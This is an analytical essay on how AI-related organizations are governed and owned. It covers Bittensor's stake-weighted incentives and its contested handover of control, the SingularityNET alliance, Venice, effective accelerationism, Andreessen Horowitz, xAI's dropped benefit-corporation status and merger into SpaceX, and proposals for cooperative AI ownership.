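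Steeves told zhou and chilli, in an interview for the crypto outlet ChainCatcher, that he learned about Bitcoin from his boss, an early supporter, at a contractor for the US military's research agency. He worked there on chips for brain implants. He began working on his own idea in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. He asked how Bitcoin had produced a supercomputer bigger than any government or corporation could build, and concluded that it had done so through incentives.

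There are two serious objections to copying Bitcoin. First, people who fear AI itself do not want a dangerous model on a network that nobody can switch off. Second, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that cryptographic tools may be well suited to guaranteeing the environment a model runs in, but are not necessarily the right tool for dealing with a model that misbehaves.

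The other objection is that Bitcoin does one simple job. A miner's answer is right or wrong, and any computer can check it, whereas the quality of a chatbot's answer is a matter of judgment. macrozack reports in *5 Lessons from Const on Campus* that Steeves ("Const" online) draws the same contrast in his talks. A network that pays for good chatbot answers has to keep adjusting how it judges them. Bitcoin's rules rarely needed to change, which is partly why it could work without anyone in charge.

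### How work earns tokens and stake earns influence

Bittensor's other co-founder, Ala Shaabana, wrote *Incentivizing Intelligence* with Hu and Dawn. The paper proposed that a market could produce machine intelligence, an idea taken from the efficiency of financial markets. Bittensor's network consists of about 128 "subnets", each a small market for one kind of AI work, such as answering prompts, storing data or training a model. Whoever creates a subnet decides what the work is and how to grade it. Miners do the work and validators grade it. Validators need stake, meaning tokens that they or their supporters have locked up to back them.

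*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) explains that the network pays for this by creating new TAO on a fixed schedule, up to a limit of 21 million, as with Bitcoin. When the paper was written, the network created 7,200 TAO a day, of which miners received 41%, validators 41% and subnet creators 18%. The daily amount halved to 3,600 in December 2025 (Weiss, 2025, *Bittensor, the AI-linked cryptocurrency founded by a former Google engineer, just halved*). Since October 2026 each subnet's owner has been able to choose the split, within limits, and may take up to 33%.

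A validator's grades count in proportion to its stake. Suppose a subnet has two miners, X and Y, and five validators, each of whom divides 100 points between the miners. The largest validator gives X 90 points and Y 10. The other four each give X 30 and Y 70. For each miner, the software finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake support, and cuts any higher score down to that level. It then averages the scores, weighting them by stake, and divides the miners' reward accordingly.

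| | Largest validator has 55% of the stake | Largest validator has 45% of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| X's average after the cut | 63 | 30 |
| Y's average after the cut | 10 | 43 |
| X's share of the reward | 86% | 41% |
| Y's share of the reward | 14% | 59% |

Four out of five validators prefer Y in both cases, but Y wins only if those four also hold most of the stake. The cut is meant to stop a minority from inflating a friend's score. But validators also earn more when their grades match the stake-weighted majority, so in the first case the four small validators would lose income by grading honestly.

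Lui and Sun examined daily records of 121,567 wallets from March 2023 to February 2025 and found that in the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could together form a majority. Stake also predicted income much better than quality did. Among miners, the correlation between trust scores and rewards was only about 0.1 to 0.3.

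The 90% figure makes ownership look more concentrated than it is. Most of the wallets belonged to miners, who need little stake, and a validator's stake can include tokens that other people have delegated to it. Among validators alone, the top 1% held a median of 66%, which is still a lot. Lui and Sun have an interest in the subject because they work for FLock.io, another decentralized AI project, but their data come from a public ledger that anyone can check.

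They suggest a cap on the stake that counts for any one wallet, but a rich holder can get around it by opening more wallets. Bittensor lets anyone join without identification, which is part of its appeal to people who distrust authorities. Without identification, however, it can't give each person one vote. It has to base votes on something scarce, such as tokens, so the rich have more votes.

In February 2025, just after the period that Lui and Sun studied, Bittensor changed how it divides new tokens among subnets. Until then, the 64 largest validators had decided the split. Now each subnet has its own token, called alpha, and the market for these tokens determines how much each subnet gets, so buying or selling alpha works like a vote. In *Recap of Bittensor's Novelty Search*, a summary by the community news site The Tao Daily, Steeves admits that the change brought Ponzi schemes and other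 scams but argues that it made the network about 100 times as efficient at allocating money. He also recalls that in 2023 and 2024 some of the best subnets were essentially spending their rewards on OpenAI credits, even though Bittensor was meant to free people from OpenAI.

### The triumvirate and the senate

The grading rules are code, and somebody has to be able to change them. Bittensor began with a single master key, called "sudo", that could change anything. Bittensor's *Governance* (2024) describes the system that was meant to replace this key as a "bicameral legislature". A triumvirate of employees of the Opentensor Foundation, the organization that developed the network, made proposals, and a senate of large stakeholders voted on them. A proposal took effect if more than half of the senators approved it and a member of the triumvirate then closed the vote.

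The senate had up to 12 seats. Under the rules in Bittensor's *Senate* (2025), a senator needed more than 2% of all the stake in the network, whether their own or their supporters'. If the senate was full, a newcomer with more stake could replace the member with the least. Each senator had one vote, so in a senate of three, two approvals were enough. The senate could reject the foundation's proposals but could not make its own.

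This check no longer exists. According to *Governance*, Bittensor's current guide, the developers had removed the senate's voting function from the software, so there was no on-chain voting in mid-2026. The triumvirate's three foundation keys control the master key directly.

The Opentensor Foundation had promised something different in *The Bittensor Delegates Charter*. It and the other signatories declare that "excessive centralization of AI poses the greatest risk to the human race". They commit to keeping AI from being totally controlled by governments, powerful corporations or "the individuals signing this document", and say governance should be "in the hands of the many rather than the few". They also promise open ownership, open-source development and full transparency about how they vote and why.

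Open ownership is the promise the foundation has kept best. Many crypto projects reserve tokens for founders and early investors before launch. Bittensor didn't, so everyone had to mine tokens or buy them. Steeves gave up an easy fortune this way, which is the strongest evidence that he meant what he said. Investors still ended up with large holdings. According to Schwartz, three firms together held about $350 million of TAO in April 2024, nearly a tenth of its market value. One of them, Polychain, had incubated the project in 2019.

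The promise about governance has fared worst. There are only three keys, and all of them belong to the foundation that signed the charter. No votes are held, so the promise to explain them no longer applies.

### Covenant AI leaves

In February 2026 Steeves resigned as chief executive of the foundation. Supporters compared this to Nakamoto's departure from Bitcoin, but Steeves played it down. The Tao Daily's *Const Follows the Satoshi Arc, Steps Down as CEO of OpenTensor Foundation* quotes him as saying "Not much will change." He would attend the same calls and keep writing the network's code, "just not with the same legal authority". A founder who gives up legal authority but keeps his influence may be harder to hold responsible than one who keeps both.

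Two months later, on April 9, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that his team was leaving Bittensor because the promise that no single entity controls the network "is a lie". Covenant was one of the network's most successful teams. It ran three subnets and had trained Covenant-72B, which Dare described as the largest decentralized training run of its kind. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Dare wrote that Steeves effectively controlled the triumvirate and made changes whenever he chose. It also reports Dare's accusation that Steeves punished Covenant by suspending its subnets' token rewards, removing its moderators' powers in its chat channels, deprecating its infrastructure and timing token sales to hurt it.

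The price of TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours and was around $262 the next morning, a total drop of 22%. Covenant sold about 37,000 TAO, worth more than $10 million, as it left, according to the crypto news outlet BSCN (2026). The sale, rather than what Dare had written, may therefore have caused some of the fall. TAO is also volatile. It fell 10.9% in a day in November 2026, and *TAO's 10.9% Slide Looks Like a Liquidity Exit* (Brooks, 2026) attributes that fall to a general retreat from crypto.

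Steeves answered the specific charges the next day, as The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports:

- On the suspended rewards, he wrote that he had no ability to suspend them. He had sold some of his alpha tokens in Covenant's subnets because the subnets weren't running, and this had affected their rewards as any other sale would.
- On moderation, he said he had briefly stopped Dare from deleting "genuine, honest criticism" and had later restored the ability.
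- On infrastructure, he wrote that he did not know what the accusation meant.
- On the token sales, he said they came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams.

Dare and Steeves may both be right about the rewards. Steeves wrote that he had no privilege beyond what normal TAO holders have, which may be true of the software. Since 2025, any large holder has been able to reduce a subnet's income by selling its tokens, without special controls. But other holders watch what a founder sells, so Steeves can affect a subnet's price just by being seen to sell, which few normal holders can do.

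Steeves did not answer the broader accusation that he controlled the triumvirate. On April 10 a new website called Tao Papers published anonymous whistleblowers' claims that 38 of the network's 41 upgrades since 2023 had come from infrastructure he controlled. Steeves disputed the claims, according to BSCN. They would be weak evidence on their own, but two months later he conceded much of the point.

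He first responded with a new rule called "Conviction". It lets people lock up a subnet's tokens to show long-term commitment, and someone who locks up enough can take the subnet over from its owner. The original threshold was 10%, and an August upgrade set it at 18% for a single holder. This gave a subnet's investors some protection against an owner who walks away, as Covenant had. TAO holders have no comparable way to replace the people who direct the whole network.

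### A handover in eighteen months

In June 2026 Steeves published an essay on the network's future, which The Tao Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Roadmap to a 1,000-Year Intelligence Federation* summarizes. He admitted that Bittensor is not decentralized in the way Bitcoin is. He argued that ownership and participation are open, but that he decides on the network's direction with a small group of trusted engineers because AI moves too fast for democratic decision-making. He also argued that decentralizing too early would lock in mediocrity. He said he would give up control once the incentives worked properly, within about eighteen months.

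The argument has some merit. Software flaws become very hard to fix once developers give up control, and Bittensor's rules need frequent repair. Bittensor's *Releases* lists eleven upgrades for July and August 2026. One corrected the previous upgrade, which had made subnets too cheap to take over. Nakamoto also ran Bitcoin almost alone at first.

But that lasted about two and a half years. Bittensor's network launched in 2021, so by the end of 2027 it will have run for about six years. Steeves will also decide when it is ready. In the essay, he divides people who respond to his changes into supporters who want clearer explanations, builders with useful feedback, and bad actors who use decentralization as a shield. He does not listen to the last group, which could easily come to include critics with real complaints about his power.

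His argument about speed would also justify the companies he opposes, since a chief executive at OpenAI or Google could equally claim that AI moves too fast for a vote. The charter's signatories thought concentrated control was the greatest danger, and on that view slower progress would be worth accepting to avoid it.

The date for the handover has moved several times. When he resigned in February, Steeves expected decentralized governance before the end of 2026. In May, according to The Tao Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*, he said it would arrive that summer and the foundation would dissolve. The initial code was supposedly complete. But on June 11, Taostats' *Governance* (2026), a guide by a company that publishes data on the network, described the code as not finalized and not yet deployed even on a network for developers. A draft of the official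 documentation, Bittensor's *Governance* (2026), wrongly called the system live as of June 24. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), updated on August 3, describes it as still in development.

By November the developers had delivered some of the economic parts of the roadmap, including Conviction and "Root Reborn", a July upgrade under which validators invest stakers' dividends in a range of subnets. The list of completed and planned upgrades did not include a voting system.

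The planned system would be a real but limited improvement on three keys. About 20 appointed people could submit proposals, and two of the three triumvirate members would have to approve a proposal within seven days. Up to 32 voters, made up of the 16 largest validators and the owners of 16 leading subnets, would then review it for one to two days. It would take effect automatically unless 51% voted against it. With all 32 seats filled, blocking a proposal would take 17 votes, one more than the validators have.

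Silence would therefore count as consent, and the reviewers, like the old senate, could stop a change but not propose one. Steeves had talked in February about choosing members by a randomized method, but under the published plan the proposers and the triumvirate are appointed, and they can be replaced only through a proposal that they submit and approve. Anthropic's trustees are similarly protected from outsiders because they choose their own successors.

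By August 2026 Steeves was also chief executive of Affine, one of the subnets that compete for the network's rewards, according to This Week in Startups' *Can a Blockchain Actually Beat OpenAI?* (2026). If he helps write the rules for dividing those rewards, he helps decide what his own subnet earns. A company's board would normally expect him to stay out of such decisions, but Bittensor has no board.

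### Goertzel, SingularityNET and an alliance that split

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularize the term "AGI", co-founded a similar project, SingularityNET, in 2017, before Bittensor launched. It is an online marketplace where developers sell AI services to one another for tokens. Unlike Bittensor, SingularityNET sold tokens to the public before its marketplace existed, and raised about $36 million in roughly a minute. A foundation runs the project and puts some major decisions to a vote of token holders.

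A 2025 academic paper calls Goertzel a "cyberlibertarian", a word critics use for people who expect digital networks to free individuals from governments, including some who would not call themselves libertarians. But he has asked for control of AI that is "democratic and intensely participatory", and often says that AGI should develop like the internet or the Linux operating system, without a single owner. *Artificial Intelligence and Innovation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a 2019 paper he wrote with Gabriel Axel Montes when describing the hope that blockchains could make AI development more democratic and equitable. He has also supported a universal basic income, which a believer in a small state would usually oppose. "Decentralist" fits him better than "libertarian", although weighting votes by tokens is an odd way to pursue democracy, because it gives more votes to people who hold more tokens.

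In March 2024 SingularityNET formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance with Fetch.ai, which builds software agents, and Ocean Protocol, which runs a marketplace for data. The three organizations hoped to compete with the large AI companies by pooling their resources. In July, after votes by token holders, they began to merge their three tokens into one. Goertzel became the alliance's chief executive, and Humayun Sheikh of Fetch.ai its chairman. Each organization kept its own leaders and legal identity.

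Ocean's foundation withdrew from the alliance in October 2025. Most holders of Ocean's token had already converted it to the alliance's token at a fixed rate and could not reverse the conversion when the foundation left. Sheikh accused Ocean of converting hundreds of millions of its own tokens, which he said were meant for the community, and moving the proceeds to exchanges to sell. Ocean denied wrongdoing.

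The code could not settle the dispute. The ledger showed which wallets had moved the tokens, but whether the people behind the wallets had been entitled to move them depended on what the organizations had promised one another, which is a question for lawyers and courts. The founders had merged their currencies but not the authority over them, so each could still act in ways that affected everyone's holdings.

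### A libertarian with an ordinary company

Erik Voorhees, a Bitcoin entrepreneur and self-described libertarian, announced in 2021 that his crypto exchange, ShapeShift, would dissolve as a company and hand control to its token holders. But when he launched an AI service, Venice, in 2024, he set it up as an ordinary private company.

Venice offers access to AI models with few restrictions on what users may ask. Voorhees presents it as a defense against surveillance and censorship. The company runs mostly open-weight models from other developers. It stores conversations in the user's browser instead of on its own servers, so it has little to hand over to a government.

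Venice introduced a token in January 2025 and gave a large part of it to its users and other people in crypto. Holders who stake the token get access to the company's computing capacity, but they don't elect its directors or vote on what it does, so the token is closer to a prepaid subscription than to a share.

This is consistent with Voorhees's beliefs. A libertarian can object to a monopoly or a state controlling AI without objecting to an owner controlling a business, as long as customers are free to leave. Steeves and Goertzel want participants to own the network, whereas Voorhees protects users mainly by giving them privacy and an alternative to the large companies. His choice also avoided the cost of training a leading model, because Venice can use models that others have paid for. It therefore needs neither a large investor nor a worldwide network of miners.

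## Accelerationists and Elon Musk: ordinary companies under founder control

Accelerationists extend Voorhees's reasoning about a single company to the whole AI industry. They think competition among companies controls AI better than any board, trust or regulator could.

### Competition as the only check

In May 2022 a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced a philosophy called effective accelerationism (e/acc). Several users replied by asking what it was, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google, though the public did not learn his name until December 2023. diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023) transcribes an online conversation between e/acc's founders and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in which Verdon recalls that he and his friends bonded over mocking effective altruists, AI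 safety and people who "seek to control our lives". The movement was therefore partly a reaction to effective altruism from the start.

Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the theory that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue from physics that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more energy, and that life and intelligence are products of that tendency. In their view, companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism is itself a form of intelligence because it moves resources to whichever organizations use them best.

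They then borrow the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. Suppose half of the AI market belongs to companies that grow by 20% a year and half to companies that grow by 10%, so the average is 15%. After a year the faster companies have 52.2% of the market, and the average growth rate has risen to about 15.2%. If all the companies had grown at the same rate, competition would not have raised the average. A regulation that makes companies more alike would therefore slow improvement.

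Their other main argument is that officials know too little to control an economy well. They see only part of it, rely on simple models and receive information that gets worse as it passes up a hierarchy. A system with one controller also fails badly if the person at the top is corrupt.

Verdon and bayeslord do not say how to organize an AI company, but their views imply that founders should choose whatever form lets them raise money and make decisions quickly, which is usually an ordinary company. By their reasoning, a company that wastes money or mistreats its customers will lose business to competitors, so no trustee has to step in. A trust that can delay a model's release would have the same weakness they see in regulators, because trustees can't predict the consequences either.

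Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* supports a similar conclusion but relies less on physics. He published it on October 16, 2023, and it opens with the sentence "We are being lied to" (Hagy, 2023, *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' says the myth of Frankenstein*). He endorses accelerationism by name, defining it as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He also lists "social responsibility" and "stakeholder capitalism" among the ideas he thinks have demoralized society. Stakeholder capitalism holds that a company should serve its workers, customers and neighbors as well as its shareholders. Benefit corporations give that view a legal form, so Andreessen's objection covers them too.

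None of this requires founders to keep control. Verdon and bayeslord value variety, so they could welcome Anthropic's trust as an experiment, as long as nobody imposed it on other companies. They even like the idea of many small "network states" with different systems of government competing for members. Their warning about a corrupt person at the top also applies to a founder with most of the votes. An accelerationist could answer that competitors limit what such a founder can do, but that holds only if the competitors are strong.

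### Extropic and Andreessen Horowitz

Verdon founded Extropic in 2022. The startup designs chips that use random electrical noise to do some of the calculations in AI models, with the aim of saving energy. In December 2023 it announced a first funding round of $14.1 million, led by the venture firm Kindred Ventures.

Extropic's structure fits accelerationism, but most chip startups have a similar one whatever their founders believe. As a private company, Extropic does not have to disclose its shareholders or the terms it gave its investors, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many votes Verdon holds. They also cannot learn much from whether it makes safety promises like those of OpenAI or Anthropic, because those promises concern the testing of large models and Extropic makes chips.

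Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, matters more for the governance of AI because it helps decide which companies get money. He founded it with Ben Horowitz in 2009, and they still lead it. The firm published the manifesto on its website, and the two founders answered listeners' questions about it on the firm's podcast, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023). As at other venture firms, outside investors put up most of the money in its funds but do not choose the investments, so the founders direct far more capital than they own.

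The firm does not require the companies it backs to share its views. It has invested in OpenAI, Musk's xAI and Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI and which promises to protect its safety work from short-term commercial pressure. Someone who believed in variety would invest this way, but so would any investor who wanted to own part of whichever company wins.

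Andreessen's beliefs are easier to see in the firm's political spending. If competition is the check on AI companies, the main danger is a government that restricts it. In 2025 the firm was a main backer of Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million and opposes candidates who favor strict AI laws. OpenAI's Greg Brockman was another backer.

Accelerationists give up very little by acting on their beliefs. Founders can keep voting control, investors can keep their profits, and both can oppose regulation on principle. Andreessen's politics have also followed his financial interests at times. *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, an encyclopedia entry about his essay, cites a New York Times report that a proposed minimum tax on billionaires turned him toward Donald Trump's campaign. He may be sincere, but his choice of an ordinary firm isn't evidence of that, because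 he would probably have made the same choice without the belief.

### What markets leave out

In the example of the two groups of AI companies, growth was the only measure of success. Suppose one group grows faster because it skips safety tests, and that this creates a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a disaster that kills millions of people. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 99%, so the market will very probably reward the careless companies for a decade. The market would correct this only after a disaster had killed millions of people. Fear of lawsuits would not stop the careless companies either, because their shareholders can lose no more than they invested.

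O'Neill and colleagues broaden this criticism, arguing that competition, profit and speed drive AI development and that all three work against safety. They accuse accelerationists of wanting to manage a 21st-century technology with an 18th-century economic system.

Critics also doubt that markets will keep power spread out. Andreessen writes in the manifesto that "markets prevent monopolies and cartels". This is plausible where newcomers can enter a market cheaply, but developing a leading AI model costs billions of dollars. If only a few companies can afford it, there is less of the variety that Verdon and bayeslord's argument depends on. People who lose their jobs to a model or live near its data center are also often not customers, so they cannot respond by switching to a competitor.

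Accelerationists reply that regulators understand the future no better than companies do, and that anyone powerful enough to stop AI everywhere would be more dangerous than a monopoly. Andreessen also thinks that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, which he calls a form of murder. Verdon and bayeslord expect evolution to favor higher intelligence. They see no need to worry about "zombie" machines, which are intelligent but not conscious, because they think these would lose out to conscious ones.

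The reply about regulators is the strongest, since governments have often misjudged new technologies and a world authority over AI could abuse its power. However, it gives no reason to think that markets can predict catastrophes. Delay would also do harm, but even a fairly low chance of a disaster that killed most people would outweigh that harm.

The evolutionary reply is much weaker, because it is not about human survival. Verdon and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that intelligence could continue in machines. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a blog post about the movement, says Verdon does not expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would have less value. But a terrible outcome can still happen. Verdon and bayeslord also say they want to follow the "will of the universe".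 One reader compared this to a doctor leaving a patient's cancer untreated because her body will return nutrients to the soil. Even if physics makes an outcome likely, people can have good reasons to resist it.

The same commenter thinks the two sides differ mainly over whether markets alone push AI toward good behavior. Many supporters were already committed to markets. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a blogger who claims to be "a radical libertarian at heart" welcomes the movement's "radically libertarian slant".

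### Musk's warnings and xAI's first year

Elon Musk does not fit any of these camps. In 2018 he called himself "actually a socialist" and a "utopian anarchist" on the same day. In 2022 he recommended a book by William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, as a close match for his philosophy. He dislikes most regulation, but in 2024 he supported a California bill, opposed by Andreessen Horowitz, that would have required the largest AI developers, including his own company, to take safety precautions.

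Musk's stated fear of AI has changed little. In 2014 he said AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling on all laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10–20%.

By then he already had a new AI company. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), from Nevada's business portal, dates the incorporation of X.AI Corp. to March 9, thirteen days before the letter's date. This was not necessarily hypocritical, since someone can want everyone to stop and still prepare for the likely case that they won't. When he introduced xAI that July, Musk said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but a pause did not seem realistic. He hoped instead to build an AI so curious about the universe that it would find humanity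 worth keeping. But he gave up very little by signing the letter, because xAI had no model to pause and six months without progress by its rivals would have helped it catch up. His support for the California bill is better evidence of sincere fear because the bill would have bound xAI too.

Musk first set up xAI as an ordinary company. The Nevada record, printed on April 14, 2023, lists for-profit articles of incorporation and no later amendment. The Future of Life Institute says xAI became a benefit corporation about a month after incorporation, while The Information found that status in a filing from late November. Even if the earlier date is right, xAI was a benefit corporation for little more than a year.

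Musk and his colleagues do not seem to have written a special mission for xAI. The Decoder quotes the company's stated purpose as creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B* uses the same words to define the general public benefit that every benefit corporation in the state must pursue. They don't mention extinction or the concentration of power, the two dangers Musk had warned about for years.

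The legal duties were also light:

- **Decisions:** Directors had to consider workers, customers, the community and the environment as well as shareholders. They did not have to put any of these groups first unless the company had said that it would give priority to a specific public benefit.
- **Reporting:** The company had to publish a yearly report that measured its social and environmental performance against an independent body's standard. The Decoder writes that an outsider had to make this assessment, but under the statute the company could grade itself without an audit.
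- **Enforcement:** The company itself, any director or a shareholder with at least 2% of a class of shares could sue over the mission, as could a few others. The public could not, and the company did not have to pay damages for failing to create a public benefit.
- **Leaving:** Holders of two-thirds of the votes in every class of shares had to agree, including classes that normally had no vote.

Under the last and strictest rule, Musk needed the consent of xAI's other investors to drop the status unless he held two-thirds of every class of stock himself.

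xAI gave up its benefit status in May 2024 without announcing it. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relays an investigation by CNBC, reports that the company had never delivered the required annual report. Nevada law allows 120 days after the end of the financial year for this. If xAI used the calendar year, its first report was due at the end of April 2024, only days or weeks before it left the system. The timing suggests that the company wanted to avoid the report, but it could be a coincidence, and Musk has not publicly explained the change.

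A month later xAI began running dozens of gas turbines to power its data center in Memphis. According to MediaPost, the pollution controls that xAI and its supplier had promised were still missing a year later. Benefit status probably would not have prevented this. The directors would have had to consider the effects on Memphis residents, but they could still have approved the turbines, and the residents could not have sued them for neglecting the mission.

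### From xAI to SpaceX

xAI then became part of two larger businesses. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus for investors, gives the dates. xAI acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter, on March 28, 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026. SpaceX treated both mergers in its accounts as deals between companies under common control, because Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time.

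| Period | Where Musk pursued AI | Legal form | Who could sue over a public mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| From December 2015 | OpenAI | Charity | Mainly state attorneys general |
| 2023 to May 2024 | xAI | Nevada benefit corporation | The company, its directors and holders of 2% of a class of shares |
| May 2024 to February 2026 | xAI | Ordinary company | Nobody, since it had no legal duty to pursue one |
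| Since February 2026 | SpaceX | Ordinary Texas company | Nobody, for the same reason |

SpaceX went public on June 12, 2026, and raised $85.7 billion, according to InternetUA's *Ілон Маск володіє 48,4% SpaceX* (2026). The public bought Class A shares, which have one vote each, while Musk holds most of his stake in Class B shares, which have ten. If all the other shares were Class A, a holder of Class B shares could outvote everyone else with about 9.1% of the company.

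Musk owns a much larger share of SpaceX. Before the listing he had 85.1% of the votes (Axios, *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*, 2026). A regulatory filing in August showed that he held 48.4% of the shares, worth over $900 billion, and more than 82% of the votes (trend.at, *Pflichtmitteilung*, 2026). He alone can choose a majority of the directors as long as he has most of the Class B votes, and the rest as long as he has most of the combined vote. SpaceX also intends to use exemptions from some of the stock exchange's governance rules, which are available to companies with a controlling shareholder.

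The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, wrote to SpaceX three days before the listing (CII 2026). It holds that votes should be in proportion to shares, because a single class of voting stock keeps the board accountable to all shareholders. It also drew attention to a bylaw that sends disputes to private arbitrators instead of courts. Investors bought the stock anyway. They were pricing the effect of Musk's control on their own returns, not its effect on everybody else, though accelerationists could take the purchases as proof that the market had accepted his control.

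### Belief, position or capital?

At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk had to explain why he had founded a for-profit AI company after giving money to a charity. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports his view that OpenAI couldn't be safe because it sought a profit. When OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, then asked about xAI, Musk conceded that being for-profit "creates some safety risk" and that xAI had that risk too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. He said he objected only to turning a nonprofit into a for-profit company, not to for-profit AI companies in general. The Mendocino Voice reports that when Savitt asked why he had never founded a nonprofit to pursue AGI, Musk replied, "I did. I created OpenAI," and asked why he would create another.

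That distinction is coherent, since a charity makes promises to donors that a company does not. But it concerns fairness to donors and doesn't explain why Musk, who feared unsafe AI, chose the form he considered riskier. He could have given xAI a charitable parent, like OpenAI's, or independent trustees, like Anthropic's, since both arrangements existed by 2023.

Musk's change of beliefs only partly explains why he backed a charity in 2015 and an ordinary company in 2023. He gave up on a pause in AI development and came to believe that a curious AI would be safer, but neither view requires an ordinary company. He had also begun to doubt the charity before it opened.

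The need for capital explains more. In the same month that xAI dropped its benefit status, it announced a $6 billion funding round, more than 150 times what Musk had given OpenAI. No charity had raised that much for AI from donors. The merger with SpaceX also gave xAI a parent company with a profitable business. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reports that SpaceX's AI unit lost $1.26 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while its Starlink satellite internet service made an operating profit of $1.7 billion. *SpaceX races toward Musk's $1 trillion dream* (Condon, 2026) reports that SpaceX as a whole lost $541 million that quarter as it sharply increased its spending on AI. Musk had proposed much the same plan for OpenAI in 2018, with Tesla's car business providing the money.

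Income also comes from a competitor. Axios reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. The money helps fund Musk's laboratory, where he faces no restraint like Anthropic's trust, which exists to limit commercial pressure.

But the need for capital doesn't explain why xAI dropped its benefit status. Anthropic raised far more than $6 billion as a public benefit corporation, and there is no public evidence that xAI's investors asked for the change. SpaceX's need for money didn't require Musk to have 82% of the votes either. The two classes of shares let him raise the money while keeping control. In June 2026, for example, SpaceX agreed to buy the coding startup Cursor for $60 billion in stock. If it issued Class A shares for the whole amount at its offer price of $135, Musk's share of the votes would fall only from about 82.4% to 81.8%.

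His position had changed too. In 2015 he was one of several founders and needed a noble purpose to recruit researchers away from Google. By 2023 he was a latecomer with his own social network and enough fame and money to attract staff and investors without a charity. He had been unwilling to share control with equals when he sought control of OpenAI in 2017, and he no longer had to. Fortune (2026) notes that SpaceX's plan for two classes of shares resembled one he had floated for Tesla. At Tesla, though, he had said he wanted less control. In January 2024 he wrote that he wanted about 25% of its votes before making it a leader in AI, enough to give him influence but "not so much that I can't be overturned". At SpaceX he had enough votes to win even if every other shareholder opposed him.

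## Socialist, cooperative and community-owned AI

Elon Musk has called himself a socialist, but most socialists would divide his votes in SpaceX among the people who build, use or are affected by the company's AI. Few other founders of AI organizations have called themselves socialists, and no well-known AI developer presents itself as socialist. Some founders have set up the shared ownership or collective control that socialists want, but they usually give other reasons, such as keeping a research tool running or protecting a language.

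### The case for common ownership

A language model learns from text written by millions of people, few of whom agreed to this use or earned anything from it. Taxpayers funded much of the underlying research. Workers label data and grade answers, often for low pay in poor countries. Investors pay for the chips and engineers, and under ordinary company law they elect the board and own the profits, as if the other contributions were free raw material. Socialists conclude that the people who supplied the knowledge and labor should also own the result.

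Matteo Pasquinelli's *The Eye of the Master* (2023) gives this argument a Marxist history, arguing that AI automates ways of working that people developed together. In *Feeding the Machine* (2024), James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant call AI an "extraction machine" and describe the data workers, artists and others whose work goes into it.

People may also have a claim to a say in AI companies because AI affects them, even if they did not help make it. A translator who loses her job to a model cannot escape the company's decisions by selling shares, as a shareholder can. In a democracy, people who must live with a decision normally get a say in it, and socialists think this should also apply to companies that could change most people's work.

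The argument from contribution faces two objections. Novelists learn from earlier novels without owing their authors a share, and one web page adds almost nothing to a model. Socialists can answer that nobody could calculate each page's value, which favors common ownership over millions of tiny payments. The argument from being affected is stronger because it doesn't depend on tracing contributions, but a government could address it through laws and taxes without changing ownership. Socialists doubt that this would work for long, since rich owners can pay to shape the laws, as Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman have tried to do.

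Trebor Scholz and Nathan Schneider have done most to turn these ideas into a plan for the internet. They promote platform cooperatives, online services owned by their workers or users, such as the Drivers Cooperative, a taxi-hailing service in New York. Some left-wing decentralists prefer token networks. *The artificial intelligence cooperative* (Terras, Anzinger et al., 2025) quotes Scholz on the "extreme lack of workplace democracy" at ordinary platforms and Schneider on how shared ownership could prevent the abuse of personal data. It also quotes Schneider's admission that the market share of platform cooperatives "remains close to negligible". Scholz mainly blames a lack of start-up money.

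Terras and colleagues also borrow Muldoon's idea of "community washing", which means describing an ordinary business in the language of community empowerment. They accuse OpenAI of something similar, because it promised to benefit all of humanity and then raised billions from investors. A vote in how an organization is run would let people object if it broke such a promise.

### A cooperative that reads old handwriting

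After searching for a year, Terras and colleagues found only one legally established cooperative that develops and hosts its own AI platform for others to use. It was READ-COOP, based in Innsbruck, Austria, whose program Transkribus turns images of historical documents into searchable text. Most of them sat on READ-COOP's board, so their praise should be treated with some caution, but their paper also reproduces documents that predate the cooperative.

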